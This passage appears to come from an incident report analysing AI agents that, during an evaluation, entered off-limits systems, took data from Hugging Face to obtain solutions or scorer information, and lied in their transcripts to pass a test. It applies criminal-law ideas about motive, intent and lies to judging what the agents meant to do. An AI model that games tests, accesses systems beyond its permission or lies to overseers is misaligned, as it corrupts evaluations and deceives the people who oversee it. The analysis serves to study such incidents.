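An investigator could apply the same method to the data stolen from Hugging Face. Agents that wanted solutions would probably have opened the solution files first and tried them on their own tasks, while agents that wanted scorer information would probably have searched for evaluation code and earlier scores. Wijk and colleagues didn't carefully examine which cheating methods agents used in their submissions, and many agents stopped before they could submit anything. But the transcripts should show what agents did with the files they downloaded.

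Criminal lawyers separate motive from intent. Motive is the reason for an act, and prosecutors usually don't have to prove it. Intent is whether the person meant to do the act or cause its results. The US Model Penal Code (1962), which many states have drawn on, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Someone who breaks into an office to read a file enters purposely, whether they want the file for money or out of curiosity.

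*United States v. Morris* (1991) applied a similar distinction to computers. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that crashed machines across the early internet. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause the damage. The appeals court held that, under the law at the time, it was enough that he had intentionally accessed computers without authorisation.

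Criminal law doesn't treat AI agents as defendants, so prosecutors would examine the state of mind of the people who built and ran them. It is still useful for an incident report to distinguish what the agents knowingly did from why they did it. The July evidence gives good support for the finding that the agents deliberately entered systems they knew were off limits, and that finding holds whether they wanted answers or the scorer's code.

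In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Jurors may infer intent from an act, but they must be free to consider other explanations. An investigator who sees an agent copy a private dataset should likewise treat an intent to steal the answers in it as one hypothesis to test.

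English judges give a similar warning about lies. Under *R v Lucas* (1981), a lie can support a finding of guilt only if it was deliberate, concerned something material, and came from a realisation of guilt and fear of the truth. Independent evidence must also show that it was a lie. People may lie for other reasons, such as shame or the wish to strengthen a true story. The July agents lied in their transcripts to pass a test, so those lies are strong evidence that the agents were trying to cheat, but much weaker evidence that they were hiding the attack from people.
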